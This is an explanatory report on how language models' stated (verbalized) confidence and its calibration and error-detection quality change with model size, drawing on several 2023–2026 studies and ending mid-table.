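# How language models' stated confidence changes with model size

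## What is a stated confidence, and how is its quality measured?

Language models get some answers wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. One way to judge how far to trust an answer is to ask the model how likely it is to be correct. The model's reply is its stated confidence, which most papers call verbalized confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists some uses for confidence scores: when the score is low, a system can decline to answer, pass the question to a stronger model, or hand it to a human expert. None of these uses works if the score has little to do with whether the answer is right.

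Larger models generally answer more questions correctly than smaller ones, but they don't necessarily state their confidence more accurately. Whether they do depends partly on how we measure the accuracy of stated confidence.

A model asked "What is 952 − 55?" might correctly answer "897" and add "Confidence: 61%", which is a numeric confidence. If it instead adds "Confidence: Medium", or hedges inside the answer with a word such as "probably", it has given a worded confidence, which someone must convert to a number before comparing it with anything.

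Both differ from token probability. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and a model computes a probability for every token it writes. This is an internal measure of confidence, which the reader of the answer never sees. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, reduce the probabilities p₁ … pₙ of a response with n tokens to one figure by taking their geometric mean:

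confidence from tokens = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 have a geometric mean of 0.6. This figure measures how likely the model is to produce the wording, not how likely the claim is to be true. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Each word follows naturally from the ones before it, so the token probabilities are high, but the sentence is false. A correct answer can also get a low probability, as when a model is asked to name any prime number below 208 and gives the token "7" a low probability simply because 11 and 13 would do just as well. Many commercial services also do not show token probabilities, so their customers cannot calculate the figure.

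Stated confidence avoids these problems in principle, because it refers to the answer as a whole and anyone can ask for it. But it is also just more output text, and Wang and Zhang warn that it may reflect a style of talking the model picked up in training rather than how reliable the answer is.

### Where the method comes from

The usual starting point is *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). Xiong and colleagues credit Lin and colleagues with the concept of stated confidence, but Lin and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration on trivia questions by the writer Gwern Branwen in 2020.

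Lin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on new examples. The examples were arithmetic questions, divided into many narrow types by operation, number of digits and format. GPT-3 answered 100 questions of each type, and they then trained it to state the share it got right as its confidence on every question of that type. If it solved 61 of the 100, the confidence label for that type was 61%. Lin and colleagues concede that these labels are crude. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplication questions wrong.

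All the training questions involved addition, subtraction or similar tasks. The fine-tuned model was then tested on other questions to see whether the skill carried over. On questions with several correct answers, its numeric confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0 (on a scale where 100 is the worst possible), well below the 37.4 for token probability and 34.1 for a single fixed confidence taken from the training set. On multiplication and division, its numeric confidence did no better than the fixed value (15.5 against 15.3), and token probability had the lowest error, at 10.4.

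In a second version, Lin and colleagues replaced the numbers with five labels, ranging from "lowest" to "highest". Random names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than these words, which suggests that GPT-3 learned the labels as a code in the training and relied little on their ordinary meaning.

In this first study, Lin and colleagues also tried two models with six and seven billion parameters, far smaller than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 they used. They left the small models out because these answered so few questions correctly that stating 0% every time would have given them reasonable calibration.

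A year later, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) asked models for their confidence without fine-tuning them. One prompt asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Another asks the model to pick a phrase from a list that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". Most later work follows this pattern. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains in the prompt that 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options.

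### What "size" and "kind" of model mean

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so a 7B model has seven billion. A base model has been trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests. Lin and colleagues started with GPT-3 as a base model, whereas the chatbots most people use are instruction-tuned.

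Developers don't always publish a model's size. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) compares eleven models, listing sizes from 2B to 110B parameters for the eight open ones and a question mark for the three from OpenAI. For commercial models, researchers often have to rely on names such as "Mini" and "Nano", which indicate the order of sizes within one family but not the sizes themselves.

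### The measures

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was "70% chance of rain". For a model the condition, in the form that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made standard, is

P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

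Overconfidence means that average confidence exceeds accuracy. Write pᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over n answers,

overconfidence = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

A negative gap means the model is underconfident. The weakness of this measure is that opposite errors cancel. A model that is 20 points overconfident on half the questions and 20 points underconfident on the other half has a gap of zero.

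Expected calibration error (ECE) deals with some of that cancelling. One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, commonly ten groups of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), and takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence within each group, ignoring its sign. The gaps are then averaged, with large groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k. Zero is perfect.

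The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, the same quantity that Lin and colleagues reported:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The score is appealing because it does not reward exaggeration. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the stated confidence is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for misstating the chance, and it is zero only when p = q. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even then. For a random guess among four options with a stated confidence of 25%, the expected score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as their baseline.

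AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", ignores the values and looks only at their order. Pick one correct answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(p of correct > p of wrong) + ½ × P(p of correct = p of wrong)

A score of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

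### Three models and 100 questions

Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% on all 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% on all 100 | 88 | 0.02 | 0.106 | 0.5 |
| C | 95% on 80, 40% on 20 | 76 of the 80, 8 of the 20 | 0 | 0.086 | about 0.83 |

For A and B, all answers fall into a single group, so ECE is the absolute difference between 0.90 and the accuracy. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum, and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. B's Brier score is therefore (88 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.106. The AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie.

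Model C is right on exactly 95% of the answers it marks 95% and on 40% of those it marks 40%, so its ECE is 0. It has 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones, which makes 1,344 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 912 of these pairs (76 × 12), and 400 are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (912 + 200) / 1,344, or about 0.83.

B's stated confidence gives no information about which 12 of its answers are wrong, even though its ECE of 0.02 is better than most real models achieve. Someone who wants to catch the errors has to check all 100 answers. With C, checking the 20 low-confidence answers finds 12 of the 16 errors, even though C gets fewer questions right than B. A and B state the same fixed confidence, and B's ECE is 0.02 rather than A's 0.45 only because B's accuracy is higher and so closer to that confidence.

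Better calibration would barely improve B's Brier score. If B stated 88% each time instead of 90%, its ECE would fall to 0, but its Brier score would fall only from 0.1060 to 0.1056. The rest of the penalty comes from giving every question the same confidence. Yang and colleagues note that a constant confidence equal to a model's accuracy is perfectly calibrated but "barely informative", so they also count how many distinct values a model uses. Saturation here means giving nearly every answer the same, near-maximum confidence, and ECE alone cannot detect it.

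Miscalibration is also the easier fault to correct without changing the model. If we test A on questions with known answers, we can learn that its "90%" answers are right 45% of the time and adjust for that. Tian and colleagues did something similar by fitting a single adjustment to ChatGPT's numeric confidences on science exam questions, which reduced ECE from 0.234 to 0.084. This kind of adjustment stretches or squeezes the values without changing their order, so it does not change AUROC.

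Real data also show that a model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models and found almost no correlation between ECE and AUROC for confidence expressed in words. In the results of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a better Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.149 against 0.183) but a worse ECE (0.141 against 0.110). This is partly because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Opus 4.5 answered more questions correctly. The Brier score is therefore awkward for comparing models of different sizes unless AUROC and accuracy are reported with it.

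### How grouping changes ECE

The ECE for the same set of answers can depend heavily on how we choose to group them. For example, a model might state 91% confidence on 50 questions and get all of them right, then state 99% on another 50 and get 45 right. With ten equal-width groups, all 100 answers fall in the top group, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so ECE is 0. With twenty, the two sets fall in separate groups, each with a gap of 0.09, so ECE is 0.09.

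The ECE of stated confidences is especially sensitive to how answers are grouped, because the confidences tend to crowd into a narrow band near the top of the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) recomputed ECE for the same set of GPT-5.2 answers to multiple-choice exam questions. It was 0.082 with ten groups of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten groups containing equal numbers of answers.

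Papers calculate ECE in different ways. Tao and colleagues use ten groups and Yang and colleagues twenty, while Tian and colleagues describe a version that squares the gaps. A difference of two or three hundredths between figures from different papers may therefore come only from the method. One remedy, used in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), is to choose the largest number of groups for which accuracy still rises steadily with confidence. A single paper uses the same grouping for every model, but this does not guarantee a fair comparison. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), a study of image classifiers, the ranking of models changed with the version of ECE, partly because of a bias that depends on a model's accuracy and grows with the number of groups. Large models are usually more accurate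 than small ones, so the same bias could distort a comparison of their ECE.

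## How large must a model be before its stated confidence is usable?

A program might send every answer with a stated confidence below 80% to a person for checking. For this to work, the program must be able to find the confidence in the model's reply (readability). The confidence must also differ between questions (variation), because no threshold can separate answers that all have the same confidence. And it must be higher, on the whole, for right answers than for wrong ones (discrimination), which AUROC measures. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, because users can correct calibration afterwards.

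According to *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024), asking for confidence only works if a model has "a strong ability to follow instructions and strong self-awareness". This seems to rule out small models. Research from 2026 supports this for discrimination, but much less for readability.

### Replies that a program can read

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven instruction-tuned models, from 0.5B to 14B parameters, for an answer letter and a whole-number confidence in a fixed format. A program could extract a confidence from more than 99% of replies for ten of the models, including the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B. For Llama 3.2 1B, it could do so for only 71.6%. So half a billion parameters can be enough for a model to state a confidence that a program can read, at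 least when the format is simple.

The prompt can matter more than the model. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited open models of 1B to 8B parameters on five benchmarks, asking 500 questions from each benchmark in five different ways. Their confidence results come from five instruction-tuned models of roughly 3B to 8B parameters. After each answer, they sent a follow-up message telling the model to reply with only a probability between 0.0 and 1.0.

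Four of the five models nearly always gave a readable confidence when asked. Whether Mistral-7B did depended on the wording of the original question. On SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, 0.2% of its replies contained a readable confidence after one version of the question, and 98.8% did after a version with no explicit instruction, even though the follow-up message was identical. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the 0.2% to 32.4%. Karmakar and Chatterjee capped these replies at eight tokens, which may explain some of the failures, because a reply that opened with a sentence would have been cut off before the number. They recommend reporting the share of readable replies for every combination of model, benchmark and prompt, because Mistral's average of 60–70% doesn't show that some combinations failed almost completely.

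Large models can fail here too. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 recent models for answers and numeric confidences on up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave no readable confidence on 65% of the questions. Cacioli's software had filled each of these gaps with a default value of 50, and the first version of the paper treated the defaults as the model's own statements and reported an AUROC of 0.530, close to chance. On the replies that did contain a confidence, the AUROC was 0.800. (These replies are not a random sample, so the true figure for all questions could be different.)

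### Saturation in models of 3B to 9B

Small models fail more consistently at varying their stated confidence. The main evidence is *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), a preregistered study, meaning that Cacioli put the predictions and planned analysis on record before collecting the data. The study tested seven instruction-tuned models, which were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and an 8B Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Each model received 524 short-answer trivia questions with the instruction "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100."

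Cacioli then applied a validity screen modelled on the checks in personality tests that catch people who tick "true" for everything. The screen treats a confidence of 50% or more as high and anything less as low, and uses two rates:

L = share of wrong answers with high confidence

F = share of right answers with low confidence

A model's confidence is Invalid if more than 95% of its ratings fall on the same side of 50%, or if it uses fewer than three distinct values. It is also Invalid if the model gives high confidence to at least 95% of its wrong answers (L ≥ 0.95), low confidence to at least half of its right answers (F ≥ 0.50), or low confidence to right answers more often than to wrong ones (F > 1 − L). The last three rules allow a margin for sampling error, and borderline cases count as Indeterminate.

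Cacioli predicted that the seven models would state at least 95% confidence on more than 60% of answers on average, and that at least four models would be Invalid. The models stated that level of confidence on 91.7% of answers on average, ranging from 72.4% to 96.8% across models, and all seven were Invalid. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated confidence below 50% in more than 500 replies each.

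The 91.7% is more useful than the seven verdicts. A model that stated 97–99% on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but this screen would reject it because every value is above 50%. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), a corrected account of the method from November 2026, applied a revised screen to the 33 models of the atlas, many of them among the strongest of early 2026. It classed 24 of the 33 as Invalid with the dividing line at 50%, but 28 or 29 as Valid with the line at 90% or 95%. An Invalid verdict at 50% is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to small models. Cacioli also withdrew a result that the 3–9B study had cited in support of the screen, that Invalid models have much lower AUROC. The comparison was close to circular because the verdicts and the AUROC came from the same answers, and a scoring error had also distorted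 it.

The 3–9B study also asked models to state their confidence in words, using ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Cacioli predicted that this would move at least two models out of the Invalid category, but it moved none. Five of the seven models stopped answering the trivia questions properly, and their accuracy fell to 0.2–4.2%, compared with 59–76% with the numeric prompt. Llama 3.1 8B was still 65.2% accurate, but only 31% of its replies were readable.

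The problem was probably the prompt, not the categories. The prompt told the models to classify how likely "the answer above" was to be correct, but there was no answer above, and the instruction didn't ask for one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used a scale with the same ten steps on four models of 27B parameters or more (GPT-4o's size is unpublished). It asked for confidence in a separate step, after showing each model the question and its own answer. These ratings helped to predict which questions a model would later decline to answer, although they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probability did. Nobody has shown that the seven small models would fail if the scale were used this way.

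### What saturation does on hard questions

A saturated confidence can suit easy questions and be far too high for hard ones, like the fixed 90% of models A and B earlier. The audit by Karmakar and Chatterjee contains both cases. The models got 16–29% right on its hardest benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They mostly had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

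| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence minus accuracy, asked for a decimal | The same, asked for a percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 60 points | 32 points |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 29% | 61 points | 70 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 78 points | 77 points |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 71 points | 70 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 67 points | 65 points |

Adding the first two columns gives average stated confidences of roughly 83% to 98%. The averages leave out prompts where fewer than 80% of replies were readable. With the percentage wording, only one prompt met this threshold for Llama-3.2-3B, so its 32-point figure is less certain than the others.

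Token probabilities on the same questions were 25 to 60 points lower than the stated confidences. For Llama-3.2-3B, the ECE was 0.085 for token probability and 0.625 for stated confidence. On the four easier benchmarks, stated confidence usually had about the same ECE as token probability, or a lower one. The audit shows that these models are overconfident on hard questions, but it did not measure AUROC, so it does not show whether they are more confident when they are right.

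### Information that does not reach the statement

In the 3–9B study, AUROC ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5 3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B. These scores are above chance, but in most models they depend on the 3–13% of replies with confidence below 95%. The other replies have nearly the same confidence, so a confidence threshold can catch only a few errors.

Cacioli argues that the models contain more information about correctness than they state. One piece of evidence is that the seven models' average confidence tracked question difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.50. This evidence is indirect, because the correlation is calculated from the stated confidence. Averaging over seven models can also reveal small differences that would be of little use in any one of them.

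In a follow-up on Gemma 3 4B, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) fitted a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was right from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. On 1,000 new trivia questions, the model's stated confidence was near the maximum for 97.7% of answers and had an AUROC of 0.554. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on where in the model the activations came from. Even the spread of the token probabilities at the start of the reply gave 0.701. The classifier had the advantage of training on 2,000 questions with known answers, but it could not have reached 0.837 if the activations held no information about correctness.

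*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In the instruction-tuned models it covers, a small set of internal components accounts for much of the overconfidence, raising the stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. If this holds generally, small models' stated confidence is unreliable partly because of how they report what they have computed, and not only because they have few parameters.

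### A test in use: school assessments

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested whether stated confidence is good enough to save money. Khan Academy, an online education provider, uses an AI system to talk to high-school students about their mathematics answers. Another model then decides whether the conversation shows that the student understood a particular idea. Burleigh used 2,100 such decisions, each also judged by three human experts, and treated the experts' majority verdict as correct.

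Three cheap commercial models made each decision, gave a brief reason, and then stated the probability from 0 to 100 that the decision was correct. When the confidence fell below a threshold, the decision of a larger model from the same company replaced theirs. Burleigh measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

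For each pair, Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the larger model's. No threshold met this condition for the Gemini pair, so Burleigh chose the one with the highest kappa.

| Small model, larger model | AUROC | Distinct values | Decisions passed on | Kappa: small alone, combined, large alone | Cost saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 13 | 7% | 0.783, 0.802, 0.819 | 76% |
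| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 36 | 47% | 0.677, 0.763, 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.678 | 3 | 13% | 0.740, 0.783, 0.810 | 81% |

A thousand decisions cost $1.64 with Claude Haiku and $9.49 with Claude Opus. Running Haiku on all of them and Opus on 7% costs about $2.30, which is 76% less than running Opus on everything. Haiku's confidence was also a good guide to which decisions to pass on. Haiku's kappa was 0.831 on the decisions that were not passed on and 0.211 on those passed to Opus, which scored 0.471 on them.

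GPT-5.4 nano used the most distinct confidence values, and its combined score nearly matched the larger model's. But because it was underconfident, it passed on almost half of its decisions.

Flash-Lite's confidence appears to have helped identify which cases to pass on, although Burleigh calls it "near-degenerate" and concludes that it could not. Passing on 13% of decisions closed 0.043 of the 0.070 gap in kappa between the two Gemini models, a larger share than Haiku's confidence closed for Claude. But Flash-Lite gave only three confidence values, which left little choice of threshold. The setting in the table already passed on everything below 99%, so the only way to pass on more was to pass on everything.

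The study covers only seven scoring criteria from four mathematics problems, and Burleigh simulated the hand-over from decisions that both models had already made. AUROC was also much lower where the experts disagreed. Haiku's, for example, was 0.620 on those decisions and 0.876 on the unanimous ones. The results show that a cheap model's confidence can be good enough to use, but not how many parameters that takes, because the companies do not publish the sizes of these models.

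### Is there a size threshold?

If confidence became usable at some particular size, AUROC should jump there. Cacioli's atlas used the same prompt for every model, and it shows no such jump among the models with published sizes:

| Model | Parameters | AUROC on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1B | 0.498 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 0.528 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12B | 0.505 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 20B | 0.793 |
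| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 0.565 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 0.771 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, without reasoning mode | 80B | 0.637 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, with reasoning mode | 80B | 0.745 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235B | 0.621 |

GPT-oss-20B does better than a model nearly twelve times its size. Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B are close in size but a generation apart, and their scores differ by 0.206. Family, generation and reasoning mode matter a lot, but the table has too few models to separate their effects from the effect of size.

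Size still has some effect at the lower end, but the improvement is gradual, with no threshold. In Shen's results, every model below 2B had an AUROC between 0.477 and 0.531, and the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, had the best score, 0.655. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), which compares ways of measuring uncertainty in reasoning models, likewise reports that stated confidence is noticeably worse at separating right from wrong answers in small models, and that it generally gets better as size increases from Qwen3-4B to GPT-oss-120B.

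In a stricter test, Shen used 200 questions with known answers to look for a confidence threshold above which one could be 95% sure that the model's error rate stays under 20%. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark had such a threshold, all with Qwen2.5 7B or 14B. In two of the three, the model's overall error rate was already below 20%, so the confidence was hardly needed. The third was Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its error rate was 21.5% overall, but 14.2% on the 43.6% of questions where its confidence was above the threshold.

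Support for the claim that only large instruction-following models give usable confidence therefore differs by requirement. On readability, the claim is wrong about size, since Shen's 0.5B model passed and GPT-oss-120B mostly failed. On variation, the 3–9B study supports the claim, but only for one plain prompt. Saturation is also not confined to small models, as the median model in the atlas stated 90% or more on 91% of questions. The claim has the most support on discrimination. Across Shen's study, the 3–9B study and the atlas, no model below 15B scored above 0.683, while several of 20B or more scored above 0.74. But size doesn't guarantee good discrimination, since Qwen3 235B scored 0.621.

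Instruction tuning helps models state a confidence but can hurt its calibration. In preliminary checks for the 3–9B study, base Llama 3 8B gave no confidence when left to continue the text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that when base Llama 3.1 8B does state percentages, their expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU is 0.348, compared with 0.513 for the instruction-tuned version in its usual chat format.

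### Could a better prompt rescue a small model?

Rewording the request has helped little so far. When Shen tried a second prompt on Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the median confidence was still 90–95%, and AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.58. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, asking for percentages instead of decimals made more of Mistral's replies readable, but all five models remained heavily overconfident.

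Larger changes to the prompt may have a larger effect. Cacioli reanalysed the data of Yang and colleagues, which cover 17 ways of asking. With the dividing line at 90%, between 19% and 60% of model-benchmark combinations were Invalid, depending on the prompt. The data include large models, so the result is not specific to small ones. The bar for a Valid verdict is also low, since Gemma 3 12B passes with the line at 95% even though its AUROC is 0.505.

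The activations of Gemma 3 4B seem to contain information about whether its answers are correct that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Fine-tuning has recovered part of this information, raising the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.774, but none of these studies shows that a prompt can do the same for a model of that size.

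## Do calibration and error detection improve as models grow?

Larger models usually have a lower ECE than smaller ones from the same family. The evidence on error detection is more mixed. In the best-documented family, error detection as measured by AUROC improves a lot up to about 4B to 8B parameters and then stops improving, while in some other families it keeps improving well beyond that size.

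### GPT-3 to GPT-4

An early source for the claim that stated confidence improves with scale is Xiong and colleagues, who compared five models in 2023. They used eight sets of questions: two of arithmetic word problems and one each on dates, counting objects, sports, multi-step general knowledge, professional law and business ethics. Their plain prompt simply told the model to read the question and give an answer and a confidence, with a note that confidence means how likely the answer is to be true. These are the averages over the eight sets:

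| Model | Parameters | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna | 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA 2 | 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | unpublished | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | unpublished | 0.180 | 0.627 |

GPT-4's average ECE is about a third of GPT-3's, but average AUROC improves much less. Results also vary a lot between tasks. GPT-4's AUROC was 0.810 on GSM8K, one of the two arithmetic sets, but only 0.520 on counting objects. On the other arithmetic set, GPT-4's AUROC was lower than GPT-3.5's (0.567 against 0.632).

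When Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step on GSM8K, it behaved like model B in the earlier example. It got 93.6% of the answers right and stated 100% confidence every time, which gives a low ECE of 0.064 but an AUROC of 0.5.

The paper attributes the improvement to "model capability", which is a better term than "size". Among the three models with known sizes, GPT-3 is the largest but scores worst on both measures, below a model with 13B parameters. The five models also came from three developers over about three years and differ in training data and methods. Any of these differences could explain why GPT-4 did best.

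### Why compare models within a family?

A model family is a set of models that a developer releases in several sizes, usually trained on much the same data with similar methods. If a 14B model states its confidence more accurately than a 4B model from the same family, size is a likely reason, but there are many possible reasons if the 4B model comes from another company.

Comparing models from different families can give a misleading picture of the effect of size. In Tao and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 70B has an ECE of 0.282 and an AUROC of 0.638, while Qwen3-14B, a fifth of the size, is better on both, at 0.266 and 0.704. Results also differ between generations of the same size. From Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 3 27B, ECE fell from 0.380 to 0.234 and AUROC rose from 0.611 to 0.718. Anyone who compared the older 27B model with a larger, newer one might attribute to size an improvement that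 came from better training.

Comparing models within a family rules out most explanations other than size, but not all of them. For example, a developer may train the small models partly on the output of the large ones.

### Qwen3 from 0.6B to 32B

Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. The models with published sizes range from 0.6B to 671B parameters. In a single prompt, the researchers asked for a short step-by-step analysis, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge if it was unsure. They did this so that the same reply could supply a numeric confidence, a worded confidence and a token probability.

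For the effect of size, they rely mainly on Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The appendix gives these results for numeric confidence in the instruction-tuned models, without reasoning mode:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 | 0.526 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9% | 0.499 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 0.370 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7% | 0.320 | 0.712 |
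| Qwen3-14B | 63.2% | 0.266 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.7% | 0.228 | 0.689 |

ECE falls at every step. About two-thirds of the fall comes between 0.6B and 4B, but there is no sign of it stopping by 32B. Even at 32B, though, it is far from zero. (Yang and colleagues report an ECE near 0.1 for models of 70B or more with suitable prompts.)

AUROC, by contrast, is close to chance at 0.6B, rises by 0.165 between 0.6B and 4B, peaks at 8B, and is back to its 4B level by 32B. In the main text, Tao and colleagues write that the 14B and 32B models "consistently outperform their smaller counterparts" on both measures, although they add that the gains level off and that 8B is competitive. The AUROC results for numeric confidence in their appendix contradict the claim that the larger models consistently do better.

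The decline after 8B is small but probably real. With roughly 10,000 usable answers per model, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.005. The difference between 8B and 14B could easily be chance, but the difference between 8B and 32B is less likely to be. Other versions of Qwen3 also peak early. Among the base models, AUROC is highest at 8B (0.660) and drops to 0.624 at 14B. In reasoning mode, it peaks at 4B (0.783) and drops to 0.733 at 32B.

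Qwen3-8B's stated confidence separates its correct answers from its errors about as well as that of much larger models. Its AUROC of 0.712 is the same as that of Llama 3.1 405B, which has fifty times as many parameters, and about the same as GPT-4o's 0.706. But Llama 3.1 405B answered 72.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.7% for Qwen3-8B, and its ECE was about half as large (0.165 against 0.320). A user of the 8B model would therefore have more errors to catch and would need to correct its confidence before reading it as a probability.

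The study leaves out replies from which the software couldn't extract an answer or a confidence, which removed 17% of replies on average and up to 5,000 for Qwen3-0.6B. To test the effect, Tao and colleagues drew random subsets of GPT-4.1 mini's answers and found that half the questions were enough to give nearly the same ECE and AUROC. However, the missing replies are not a random subset. Some are missing because the model ran out of space before finishing its reasoning, which probably happens more often on hard questions. The fall in ECE from 0.663 to 0.228 is probably too large for the missing replies to explain, but the small differences in AUROC among the larger models are less certain.

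### Other families in the same study

The appendix also allows the same comparison for other families, which the main text doesn't discuss in detail:

| Family | Sizes | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.554, 0.389, 0.321, 0.251 | 0.596, 0.642, 0.683, 0.709 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 0.782, 0.525, 0.347, 0.234 | 0.513, 0.616, 0.678, 0.718 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 0.361, 0.282, 0.165 | 0.599, 0.638, 0.712 |
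| GPT-4o | mini, full | 0.286, 0.208 | 0.740, 0.706 |
| GPT-4.1 | nano, mini, full | 0.243, 0.168, 0.176 | 0.712, 0.765, 0.748 |

In the three open families, both measures improve with every increase in model size. Llama 3.1's AUROC rises more from 70B to 405B than from 8B to 70B. The early peak at 8B is therefore specific to Qwen3.

However, the open families end up with similar AUROCs. The largest Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models score between 0.709 and 0.718, and Qwen3 was already in that range at 8B. Qwen3 may simply have reached the same level with fewer parameters. Several commercial models in the study score above 0.75, so this level isn't a hard ceiling.

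The results are less consistent for the OpenAI models. GPT-4o has a lower ECE than GPT-4o mini but is worse at error detection, and the full GPT-4.1 is slightly worse than GPT-4.1 mini on both measures.

### Models with the same accuracy can differ widely

If better confidence came automatically with better answers, models with similar accuracy would have similar ECE and AUROC. Tao and colleagues argue that they don't, but their main example is weak. They describe Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode as having excellent confidence despite a moderate accuracy of 67%. Their appendix gives its accuracy as 88.0%, one of the highest in the study. (The lower figure may count unreadable replies as wrong.)

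Other models in the appendix make the point better. These six all got between 77% and 79% of the questions right:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.081 | 0.790 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 78.4% | 0.112 | 0.757 |
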